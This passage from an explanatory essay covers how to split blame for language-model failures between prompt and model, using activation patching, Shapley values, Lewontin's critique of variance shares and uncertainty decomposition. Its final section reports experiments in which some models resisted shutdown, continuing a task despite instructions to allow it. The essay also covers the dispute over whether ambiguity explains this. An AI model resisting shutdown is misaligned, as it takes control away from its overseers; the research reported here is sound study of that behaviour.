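4. measures how far the output has moved toward that of the working prompt, and
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other components.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the model's raw score for "Bern" minus its raw score for "Geneva". The share of the effect restored is

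(patched difference − failing difference) / (working difference − failing difference)

The share is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the working prompt's result. The table gives invented scores for patches to two attention heads. The last column shows how often the model would choose "Geneva" at temperature 1 if the two answers were the only ones possible.

| Run | "Bern" | "Geneva" | Difference | Share restored | Chance of "Geneva" |
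|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working prompt | 14 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 2% |
| Failing prompt | 11 | 13 | −2 | 0% | 88% |
| Failing, head 1 patched | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Failing, head 2 patched | 11.5 | 12 | −0.5 | 25% | 62% |

Patching head 1 changes the most likely answer to "Bern". Patching head 2 doesn't, but it restores a quarter of the difference. An investigator who counted only changed answers would miss this effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can also detect components that push against the right answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a version of the formula above, notes that the result can fall below 0 or above 1.

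The two prompts determine what patching can show. If the working prompt had "Bern" in place of the first "Geneva", the saved activations might contain the right answer. A large restored share could then show only where the model stores the city name from the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

### When another component takes over

The investigator can also copy from the failing run into the working one. This tests whether disrupting a component is enough to make the model lose the right answer, rather than whether repairing it is enough to restore that answer.

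The two directions can point to different components. Suppose two heads each carry the name "Geneva" forward, and either is enough to cause the error. Repairing one of them in the failing run changes nothing, because the other still carries the name. Copying either head's failing activation into the working run does cause the error, so only this direction finds them. If the error needs both heads, only repairing them in the failing run finds them. (The lines of a system prompt present the same difficulty when an investigator removes them one at a time.)

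*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the two directions is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. The next table continues the example with head 1 and gives the logit difference for each combination.

| | Rest of the model runs on the failing prompt | Rest of the model runs on the working prompt |
|---|---|---|
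| Head 1 from the failing run | −2 | 3 |
| Head 1 from the working run | 1 | 4 |

Repairing the head in the failing run raises the score from −2 to 1, which is 50% of the 6-point gap between the prompts. Disrupting it in the working run lowers the score only from 4 to 3, or 17% of the gap. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 3 + (−2) = −2, calculated the same way as for two prompts and two models.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the later layers simply add the head's effect to that of everything else. Their experiments with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) fit this result. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions gave almost the same ranking of the attention heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task about names, where the second prompt contained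 unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

A standard test in this field uses an unfinished sentence with two names, one of them repeated, such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to". The model should continue with the name that appears only once, "Anna". Certain attention heads normally copy the right name, but if researchers disable them, backup heads do much of the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled component still showed up in the results but looked much less important than it was.

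Interactions also make it hard to predict the effect of altering many components together. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations of all 144 heads hurt performance on the names task less than replacing those of only the 26 heads researchers had identified as responsible for it.

### Removing the heads that repeat a false number

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* combines a knowledge check with an intervention on attention heads. The researchers tested three models of about 7 billion parameters that take images and text. They kept only the pictures for which a model gave the right count when asked how many objects there were. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three.

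With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they increasingly repeated the false number in the prompt, in some cases 80% to 90% of the time. They were also less certain of the larger counts when asked directly, so a model that passes a knowledge check may still repeat a false claim from the prompt.

To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced each head's output with an average, which removes its information about the particular input. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true one. They then removed the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

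| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false number, before | 43% | 57% | 64% |
| After removing random heads | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| After removing the chosen heads | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Gives the true number, before | 46% | 38% | 31% |
| After removing the chosen heads | 78% | 71% | 71% |

Some answers stopped repeating the false number but still did not give the true one. In Qwen2-VL, repetitions of the false number fell by 53 percentage points, while true counts rose by 33. The remaining answers gave neither number, and some contained no number.

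When the prompt named a wrong color, removing the same heads also cut the share of answers that followed the prompt, from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. This is especially good evidence because the researchers had chosen the heads using the counting task, so the result can't come from picking heads that happened to work best on colors.

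The side effects were small. Accuracy on the ordinary counting question rose by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about 1 point in the others. On MM-Vet, a broader test of image understanding, Janus-Pro lost 1.7 points and Qwen2-VL lost 1.1. When the models had to repeat a sentence from the prompt if it matched the picture, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 96%, and the others' did not change. The prompt never contradicted the picture in these tests, so they don't show whether the models would still follow the text if a user correctly pointed out a miscount.

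Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision components but use the same language model, Qwen2. Five of the ten most influential attention heads were the same in both models, including the top two. The tendency to repeat the prompt therefore probably comes from the shared language model. Comparing the two models' failure rates alone would not have shown this.

### The same error, explained twice

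The false number in the prompt and the heads that repeated it both caused the errors in this experiment. The models had counted the objects in these pictures correctly when the prompt contained no false number, so removing it would have prevented nearly all of the errors. Removing the heads prevented 84% to 97% of them, depending on the model. As with smoking and drinking, the shares add up to far more than 100% because most of the errors needed both causes.

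A prompt can affect the answer only through the model's internal computation, which makes it difficult to separate the prompt's effect from the model's. Each activation depends on both the prompt and the weights, so it can't be attributed to either alone. For example, when an attention head copies a number from the prompt, its output depends on weights that were set before the user wrote anything and on the number the user supplied.

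Causal mediation analysis, the theory behind activation patching, makes this explicit. It divides the total effect of changing the prompt into an effect through the component, an effect around it, and their interaction. For head 1 in the example, the first is 1 − (−2) = 3 and the second is 3 − (−2) = 5, so

total effect = 3 + 5 − 2 = 6

The whole 6-point difference comes from replacing one word in the prompt while the weights stay the same. Patching shows which paths through the model carry that effect. Even if patching one attention head restores 100% of the difference, the prompt change still accounts for all of it.

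Copying from the prompt can be the right behavior. A company that gives its model the current returns policy wants the answer to come from that page, even if the model learned an older policy in training. Removing the attention heads that do the copying might stop the model from accepting false claims but also make it ignore correct documents. A developer would need to test the model on both before choosing this repair over an edit to the prompt.

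### Right answer, wrong route

An intervention can also restore the right answer through computation that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Such activations can trigger hidden circuits and misleadingly appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

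Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when an investigator patches only part of an activation. An activation is a list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in space and change its position along one direction, v. If p is how far an activation extends in that direction, the patched activation is

failing activation + (p from the working run − p from the failing run) × v

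Suppose a component's activation has only two numbers, (1, 0) with the working prompt and (−1, 0) with the failing one. The first number doesn't affect later layers. The second would make them produce "Bern" if it rose to 1, but it is 0 with both prompts. Copying the whole activation from the working prompt to the failing one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

Suppose the investigator patches only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two values of p are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the formula adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The model answers "Bern", and the investigator may conclude that this component normally determines the answer, although it has no influence in either original run.

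Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 on the names task, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the answer. They also used DAS to find a direction elsewhere in the model that further experiments confirmed, so they don't reject the method.

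Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they show that the proposed test for an illusion can also reject sound explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether patching still works. In a toy network from the original paper, one hidden unit plainly carries the input to the output. Patching that unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5, but after the removal, patching changes it only to 1.8, so this would count as an illusion under the test.

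Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The model got the names task right 91.6% of the time, but patching MLP layers produced the expected change of name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the logit difference, which can change substantially without changing the answer. These objections weaken the case that such illusions are common in real models, but the arithmetic still shows that a successful patch along one direction need not reveal how the model normally works.

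*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) investigated the problem by planting hidden routes in four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. These routes did nothing on the ordinary test prompts. After an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen could switch the routes off to see whether its success depended on them.

When the planted routes were of the more easily detected kinds, they were the main cause of 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task. Measuring how far a patched activation was from its nearest natural neighbors did not reveal these false successes. On the pronoun task, the false successes tended to have activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did.

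The problem was much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later layers. The rate was about 30% in one test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had deliberately kept DAS away from the directions that normally carry the information. To detect these false successes, they limited each later unit to its usual range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This method can miss routes that combine ordinary values in an unusual way, so the true rates may be higher.

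### Many circuits fit the same behavior

Several internal explanations can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks so small that the researchers could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

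The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task by themselves. They found 85 that made no errors, and each had an average of 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. They then started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as the steps of either algorithm should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Neither approach showed which algorithm the network used.

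Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was left unused. Language models learn many tasks, so these tiny networks may exaggerate the problem for them, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it might not arise at a larger scale. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since two very different explanations may differ in size by only one unit.

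*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuits researchers discover are highly unstable, and suggests describing a range of possible circuits instead of a single true one. It also recommends distinguishing the search method's noise from real differences in how the model handles different inputs. An investigator could repeat the search on several samples of similar prompts and report how often each head appears in the resulting circuits.

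Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly because its explanations help people predict and control a model, even if they don't describe its usual mechanism. A developer who only wants to reduce errors can measure the failure rate and side effects after changing a component. In Qwen2-VL, changing the three heads reduced the repetition of false numbers from 57% to 3%, and that result would stand even if the account of what the heads do were wrong.

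An incident report needs more evidence to explain how the model made the error. In the color test, removing the chosen heads made all three models less likely to accept the wrong color, but the wording of their answers changed in different ways. The share of answers that kept the prompt's phrasing fell from 92% to 65% in Janus-Pro but rose from 40% to 54% in Qwen2-VL. Heads with similar effects on error rates may therefore have different functions.

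## When shares of blame have no single answer

People who commission an investigation often want the blame split into percentages, such as "60% prompt, 40% model". The company in the running example can't produce such a split, even though it has exact failure rates for all four pairings of model and prompt.

Suppose a company switches from model A with prompt P to model B with prompt Q. Failures fall from 40 per 100 to 8, so the two changes together remove 32. The credit each change gets depends on which one the company counts first.

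| Order of the changes | Credit to the prompt | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt first, then model | 30 | 2 |
| Model first, then prompt | 4 | 28 |
| Average of the two orders | 17 | 15 |

Changing only the prompt removes 30 failures, and changing only the model removes 28. Making both changes removes 32, which is 26 fewer than the sum of the separate effects. That difference is the interaction from the two-by-two table, and whichever change comes first gets credit for all of it. The DALL-E results of Jahani and colleagues have the same ambiguity, since prompting's share of the gain was 48% in one order and 12% in the other.

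### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages each factor's credit over every possible order. Shapley proved that it is the only division that always meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two factors that always contribute equally get equal shares.
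- Null player: a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the total is a sum of parts, a factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the parts.

The axioms' shares of 17 and 15 can be derived by splitting the 32 into three parts: 30 that appears whenever the prompt changes, 28 that appears whenever the model changes, and −26 that appears only when both change. The model makes no difference to the 30, so all of it goes to the prompt. For the same reason, all of the 28 goes to the model. The −26 depends on both changes in the same way, so symmetry assigns −13 to each. Linearity then allows the company to add these up, which gives 30 − 13 = 17 for the prompt and 28 − 13 = 15 for the model.

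The 30, the 28 and the −26 come from the company's data, but cutting the −26 in half is justified only by the symmetry axiom. Someone who thinks prompts usually change before models might give the prompt-first order a weight of 90%, which would make the split 27.4 and 4.6. Someone else might divide the 32 in proportion to 30 and 28, which keeps symmetry but violates linearity and gives about 16.6 and 15.4. More runs couldn't show which of these people is right, because the two already agree about every failure rate.

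The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one change. If prompt Q differs from prompt P in two lines, and the company treats each line as a separate factor, there are three factors and six orders to average over.

| How the company counts the prompt edit | Credit to the prompt | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| As one change | 17 | 15 |
| As two lines, with no effect unless both change | 12.7 | 19.3 |
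| As two lines, either of which has the full effect | 21.3 | 10.7 |

In the middle row, the model overtakes the prompt although all four failure rates are the same as before.

A convention may be all the company needs if, for example, two teams have to share a bonus for removing 32 failures. They can agree in advance to use the Shapley value. But the company shouldn't use the 17 to plan its next step, because switching from P to Q removes 30 failures with model A and 4 with model B, not 17 with either.

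### Lewontin's argument

Variance shares don't depend on order, because the calculation treats prompt and model alike and reports their interaction separately. The best-known objection to reading them as shares of causation comes from genetics, where heritability is the share of a trait's variance within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Some had argued that because IQ scores were highly heritable, spending more on education would do little to change them.

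Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of his 1974 paper, argues that heritability can't support such conclusions. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. When two causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can say how much of the result came from each.
2. Analysis of variance therefore answers a different question, about how far results in a population depart from their average as genes or environments vary.
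3. The answer depends on which genes and environments that population contains, and on how common each of them is.
4. It would hold more generally if the effects were additive, meaning that a change of environment made the same difference whatever the genes.
5. In living things, effects are often not additive.

He concludes that variance shares describe a particular population at a particular time and do not apportion causes.

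Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, we can't tell who did more by comparing the amount of brick with the amount of mortar. A prompt and a model are like the two men in the second case.

His evidence against additivity includes an experiment on fruit fly larvae that carried different versions of a chromosome and were raised at three temperatures. Some versions did badly at all three, but most did well at some temperatures and worse at others, and which of two versions did better often depended on the temperature.

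The argument implies that removing all the differences between models can increase the variance among failure rates. In the company's table, the four rates have a variance of 170.75, and differences between models make up a third of it. If the company standardizes on model A, the remaining rates are 40 and 10, and their variance is 225, which is 32% higher.

Lewontin mainly argued that high heritability doesn't make intervention pointless. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely in a new environment. Otherwise, he noted, nobody could treat inherited metabolic disorders. Likewise, a small prompt share doesn't show that rewriting the prompt is useless. In Haase and colleagues' study, prompts accounted for only 4% of the variance in how many ideas models gave, but an instruction to list exactly five would probably have had a large effect.

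### How far the replies succeed

The claim that nobody can apportion a single result may be too strong. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, argues that we can measure each cause's contribution to one plant's height, as long as we say what we are comparing that cause with. In his invented data, a genetically modified plant given expensive fertilizer grows to 85 units. It would have been 30 units shorter with average fertilizer and 5 units shorter if it had been a normal breed. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different comparisons and don't divide the 85 units between the two causes. If we compare with having no genes or no environment at all, each cause is responsible for the full 85 units.

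Another reply is that a local result can still be causal. Sesardic (1993), in *Heritability and Causality*, considers the standard objections to heritability "greatly exaggerated". Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, finds him convincing on this point, because showing that one factor makes a difference in a specific setting is enough for a minimal causal claim. Lewontin wants causal claims that also hold in other settings. Oftedal thinks Sesardic and Lewontin disagree partly because they mean different things by genetic causation.

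Variance shares can have an exact causal meaning for a stated population. Lu and Bourrat (2022) show in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* that, without interaction, heritability is the proportion by which variance would fall if every individual had the same genotype. In their example of plants at three temperatures, that proportion is 60%, whichever genotype the plants share.

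When genotype and environment interact, the choice of genotype does matter. In a second example, heritability is 50%, but giving every plant one genotype would cut the variance by 66% and giving them the other would cut it by 34%. Heritability is the average of the two. The company's model share works the same way. Standardizing on model A raises the variance by 32% and standardizing on model B lowers it by 98%, for an average reduction of 33%, which equals the model's share. The share therefore describes the average effect of standardizing, but a company that can choose between A and B has no reason to care about that average.

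Shares are more useful when interaction is small, because each change then has about the same effect everywhere. Sesardic argues that interaction is often small, and that results should also carry over to environments close to the original ones. Oftedal doubts both claims. She points out that he offers no direct evidence that interaction is rare in complex human behavior, and that it may be impossible to tell which environments are close. It is hard to tell which prompts are close for the same reason, since extra quotation marks can do more damage than a complete paraphrase.

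Finding little interaction in one experiment doesn't show that there is little interaction overall, either. Lewontin warns that testing a restricted range of environments usually hides much of the interaction that exists over the full range. If the company had tested only prompts that resemble Q, models A and B might have looked nearly interchangeable, and it would have missed the 28-point gap between them with prompt P.

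Defenders of heritability also reply that human geneticists have little else to work with. Lewontin would prefer a norm of reaction, a table or graph of how each genotype turns out in each environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* notes that these are almost impossible to produce for complex human traits, because nobody can raise copies of the same person in many environments. But an engineer can run identical copies of a language model on any number of prompts, and the company's table of four failure rates is already a small norm of reaction. The table holds more information than the variance shares, which can be calculated from it but can't be converted back into the failure rates.

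### Adding one terrible prompt

Suppose somebody at the company adds a third prompt, R, so garbled that model A fails 90 times in 100 and model B fails 80 times. The models and their failure rates with P and Q stay the same.

| Share of variance | Prompts P and Q | Prompts P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 42% | 93% |
| Model | 33% | 4% |
| Interaction | 25% | 3% |

In both experiments, switching from model A to model B removes 28 failures per 100 with prompt P and 2 with prompt Q. But a report on the first experiment might conclude that prompts and models matter about equally, and a report on the second that the choice of model hardly matters. Adding a terrible model instead of a terrible prompt would usually increase the share attributed to the model.

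This problem is worse than Lewontin's argument suggests because it doesn't depend on interaction. Even when effects are additive, their shares of the variance depend on the mix of genes and environments. Lewontin writes that the mix becomes irrelevant in that case, which is true only of the effects themselves. Suppose model A fails 30 times with one prompt and 20 with another, while model B fails 20 and 10 times. There is no interaction, and prompt and model each account for half of the variance. Now add a third prompt, with which A fails 60 times and B fails 50. There is still no interaction, since B fails 10 fewer times than A with every prompt, but the model's share of the variance drops from 50% to 8%.

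Northcott shows how this can lead to a bad decision. He imagines a farm with equal numbers of plants in each of the nine combinations of three fertilizers and three breeds, where fertilizer and breed don't interact. Fertilizer accounts for 97% of the variance in height. Suppose the farmer can afford either to increase the share of plants on expensive fertilizer from a third to 40% or to switch every plant to the best breed. The fertilizer change would add 3 units to average height, and the breed change would add 5. The farmer should change the breed, although it accounts for only 3% of the variance.

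Differences in the range of prompts and models studied also explain much of why published prompt shares vary from under 3% to about half. Haase and colleagues included prompts meant to make answers more original, and they compared models as different as the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo and Gemini 3 Pro. Romanou and colleagues damaged the text of their prompts and calculated each prompt share within a single model, so none of the variance could come from differences between models.

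Messing, who found a share of 2.7% on MMLU, allowed much less variation. His method requires prompt variants to keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. These rules make sense for measuring the same ability each time, but they exclude many of the changes that affect models most. One prompt in his data, the only one that didn't ask for a letter, is close to prompt R, since including it would have raised the share to 70%.

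No single prompt share is correct for language models, so none of these figures is the right one. Messing advises readers to treat his method as a diagnostic tool, not a mechanical rule, because its recommendations depend on the prompts and graders in the pilot study. He also recommends varying the factors that vary in deployment. For the company, that would mean drawing prompts from its own logs instead of inventing good and bad ones.

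### Differences or ratios

Whether two factors interact at all can depend on how the investigator measures change. Here is another invented table.

| Failures per 100 runs | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 |

Prompt Q cuts failures from 40 to 20 with model A and from 20 to 10 with model B. The prompt and the model therefore interact if we measure effects as differences (40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 10), but not if we measure them as ratios, because Q halves the failure rate with either model. When we count failures removed, the effect credited to each change depends on whether we switch the prompt or the model first, since the first switch removes 20 failures and the second removes 10. The order doesn't matter when we count halvings, because each switch halves the failures once.

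Other common measures give different answers again. Q cuts the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by 63% with A and 56% with B, a slight interaction. If the company counts successes instead, Q raises them by a third with A (from 60 to 80) but only an eighth with B (from 80 to 90). The joint attribution score for this table is 0.11 with ordinary failure rates and zero with their logarithms, because logarithms turn ratios into differences.

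The right measure depends on the question. If every failure costs the company a $5 refund, the difference in failure rates matters, and the better prompt saves twice as much with model A. If there is reason to think the prompt fixes a constant proportion of errors, ratios may better predict how it will perform on a third model. Anyone who reports only that prompt and model "interact" should also state the scale used.

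Some interactions appear on every reasonable scale. If model A fails less often than model B with one prompt but more often with another, the better model depends on the prompt, so no scale that ranks higher failure rates as worse can make the effects additive. The company's original table has no such reversal, so in principle some scale would remove its interaction. But that scale would have to treat a rise from 8 failures to 10 as equal to a rise from 12 to 40, which nobody affected by the failures would accept.

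### Effects that stay well defined

Northcott proposes a simple alternative to variance shares, which is to measure a cause by the difference it makes:

strength of a cause = result with the cause at its actual level − result with the cause at a stated baseline, with the same background conditions

For model A, using prompt P instead of Q causes 40 − 10 = 30 extra failures per 100. With prompt P, using model A instead of B causes 40 − 12 = 28. Adding prompt R to the experiment, regrouping the lines of the prompt or changing the order of a calculation wouldn't change either number. The two numbers don't have to add up to 32, because each is the effect of a different change from the same starting point.

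The company also needs these numbers to make a decision. If editing the prompt is cheap, it can do that first and remove 30 failures. Switching from A to model B while keeping Q would then remove only 2 more. The company can judge whether that is worth the price without deciding how much of the original problem was the model's fault.

Often the company will want an average over many prompts, for example because its customers write their own. The average effect of replacing A with B is

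sum over prompts p of (share of requests that use p) × [f(A, p) − f(B, p)]

If 80% of requests use P and 20% use Q, replacing A with B removes 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 2 = 22.8 failures per 100 requests. If the proportions are reversed, it removes 7.2. Each figure is correct for its own mix of requests. Prompt R affects neither figure unless customers use it.

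## What it shows when a clearer prompt removes the failure

Most people who debug a language model rewrite the prompt a few times instead of running a crossed experiment. If a clearer prompt fixes the error, they blame the old prompt, and if no rewrite fixes it, they blame the model. Anh-Hoang and colleagues' rule for hallucinations works the same way.

Rewriting a prompt can reduce failures because the old prompt was ambiguous, so even a perfect model would have had to guess what the user wanted, or because a weak model needed extra guidance to follow a clear request. The failure rates before and after may be identical in the two cases. In the running example, replacing prompt P with prompt Q cuts model A's failures from 40 per 100 to 10. The company may decide from this that P was unclear, but model B fails only 12 times per 100 with P, which suggests that P is clear enough for some models.

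### Ambiguous question or uncertain model?

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. One of their examples is the question "Who is the president of this country?" A model that knew every president in the world would still not know which one to name. Their method has three steps:

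1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as one saying that the country is the US.
2. The investigator adds each clarification to the question in turn and samples several answers.
3. The investigator compares how much the answers differ between clarifications with how much they vary within each one.

The measure of variation is entropy. If p(y) is the share of runs that give answer y, then

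H = −[sum over y of p(y) × log₂ p(y)]

H is 0 if every run gives the same answer, and 1 bit if the runs split evenly between two answers. Pooling the answers from all the clarifications gives

entropy of the pooled answers = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within a clarification

The disagreement term is mutual information, here the number of bits that the clarification reveals about the answer. Hou and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the question. Under an assumption discussed below, the uncertainty that remains after clarification is the model's own.

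Suppose a customer asks the company's model, "How many days do I have to return it?" The policy allows 30 days for clothes and 60 for electronics, and the two kinds of purchase are equally common. The table shows three invented models.

| | Says "30" if told it's clothes | Says "30" if told it's electronics | Pooled entropy | Between clarifications | Within clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
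| Knows the policy | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Sometimes mixes up the two rules | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

The pooled answers are half "30" and half "60" in every row. But the first model answers correctly once the question includes what the customer bought, so the original question was at fault. The second model still guesses even with that information, so a clearer question won't help.

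Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. In a random pair of one ambiguous and one unambiguous question, the ambiguous one had the higher disagreement score about 72% of the time. The entropy of the answers to the original question was higher for the ambiguous one 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

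The method depends heavily on good clarifications. On AmbigQA, the score rose from 72% to 90% when the researchers used the clarifications supplied with the dataset instead of GPT-4's. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle, such as a question about the lowest number on the FM dial, whose answer depends on the country. On a second dataset, where the researchers had deliberately made the ambiguities obvious, the method scored 81% with generated clarifications and 97% with the supplied ones.

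The investigator can clarify one part of a prompt at a time. If clarifying the developer's instructions produces a lot of disagreement and clarifying the user's question produces none, the company knows to rewrite the instructions. The method can also expose ambiguity that doesn't show up in reruns. A model might take "this country" to mean the US in every run, so its answers to the original question would have no entropy, even though they would be wrong for users in France.

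Disagreement between clarifications is still imperfect evidence of ambiguity. Unambiguous AmbigQA questions had an average disagreement score of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Some of that 0.28 may be chance, because the researchers estimated the spread of answers from samples of ten. If a model guesses evenly between two answers, ten runs under each of two clarifications will show an average of about 0.04 bits of disagreement, and more clarifications or more possible answers raise the figure. The added words may also have affected the model in ways unrelated to their meaning. A neutral edit could help check for this.

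The within-clarification term is harder to interpret because, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, it measures the model's uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole legitimate reason for answers to vary. "Suggest a name for my gray cat" has many good answers however much the user clarifies it, and a model that offers a different one each time isn't showing ignorance. Neither term measures accuracy. A model that always says "45 days" scores zero on both, as does one that always repeats the chewing gum myth.

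### The dispute over shutdown

Researchers disagree about what a clearer prompt shows in experiments on whether models allow themselves to be shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad (2026) describes the setup in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model worked through a list of math problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems anyway.

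According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to comply with a shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

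Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, and that some resisted in up to 97% of trials despite being explicitly told not to interfere. The rates Thorstad quotes for instructed models come from trials with the instruction in the user's message, which presumably explains why they are lower.

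Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When told to comply with any shutdown, the model did so immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. The team then added that this instruction took precedence over all others and that the model should comply by requesting the next problem as usual. Compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 runs and stayed there when the team warned the model that a newer one would replace it. The same wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

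BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week student project, reproduced the effect in the environment that Schlatter and colleagues built. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the plain instruction and in none of another 100 with wording modeled on DeepMind's. By the earlier rule of thumb, zero in 100 still allows a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 allows up to about 0.3%.

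The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance. The model had orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which came first. In its written reasoning, the model often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. In a further test that supports this conclusion, the shutdown request arrived only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time, even with the original instructions. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya generalize this into a rule that if clarifying the priorities eliminates a behavior, ambiguity about the user's intent probably produced it.

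Critics object that the original instruction was clear enough. In the version that BlueDot used, the words "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task" give shutdown priority over the task. A person would understand that, and several models had no trouble with it either. In the first round of these experiments, in July 2025, Claude 4 Opus never resisted shutdown, with or without the instruction.

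Critics also worry that a clearer instruction fixes only the behavior it mentions. A developer can tell a model to put shutdown first, but can't list in advance every other instruction the model might disregard to finish a task. The DeepMind team agreed that its wording was not a general solution and that resistance might return in a modified environment. Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, tried a version with a robot in February 2026. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

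The DeepMind result is harder to interpret because the team changed the prompt in two ways. They gave shutdown priority and also explained how to comply, after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the right way to accept a shutdown. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so some of the original 16% were probably failed attempts to comply. Testing the priority statement without the explanation would show how much each contributed.

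The experiments are fairly good evidence against a strong drive to survive. Such a drive should have shown up when the model learned that another model would replace it, or when the shutdown came after the task, and it did not. The experiments can't rule out a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. The two research groups also disagree less about motive than the dispute suggests, since the title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks and not to self-preservation.

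But the model can still be at fault without a survival drive. Putting a task ahead of a plain instruction to stop is also a tendency of the weights, and other models given the same prompt did not show it. The resistance goes away if the developer changes either the wording or the model. The two sides disagree about whether a model ought to handle the original wording, and further trials can't settle that.

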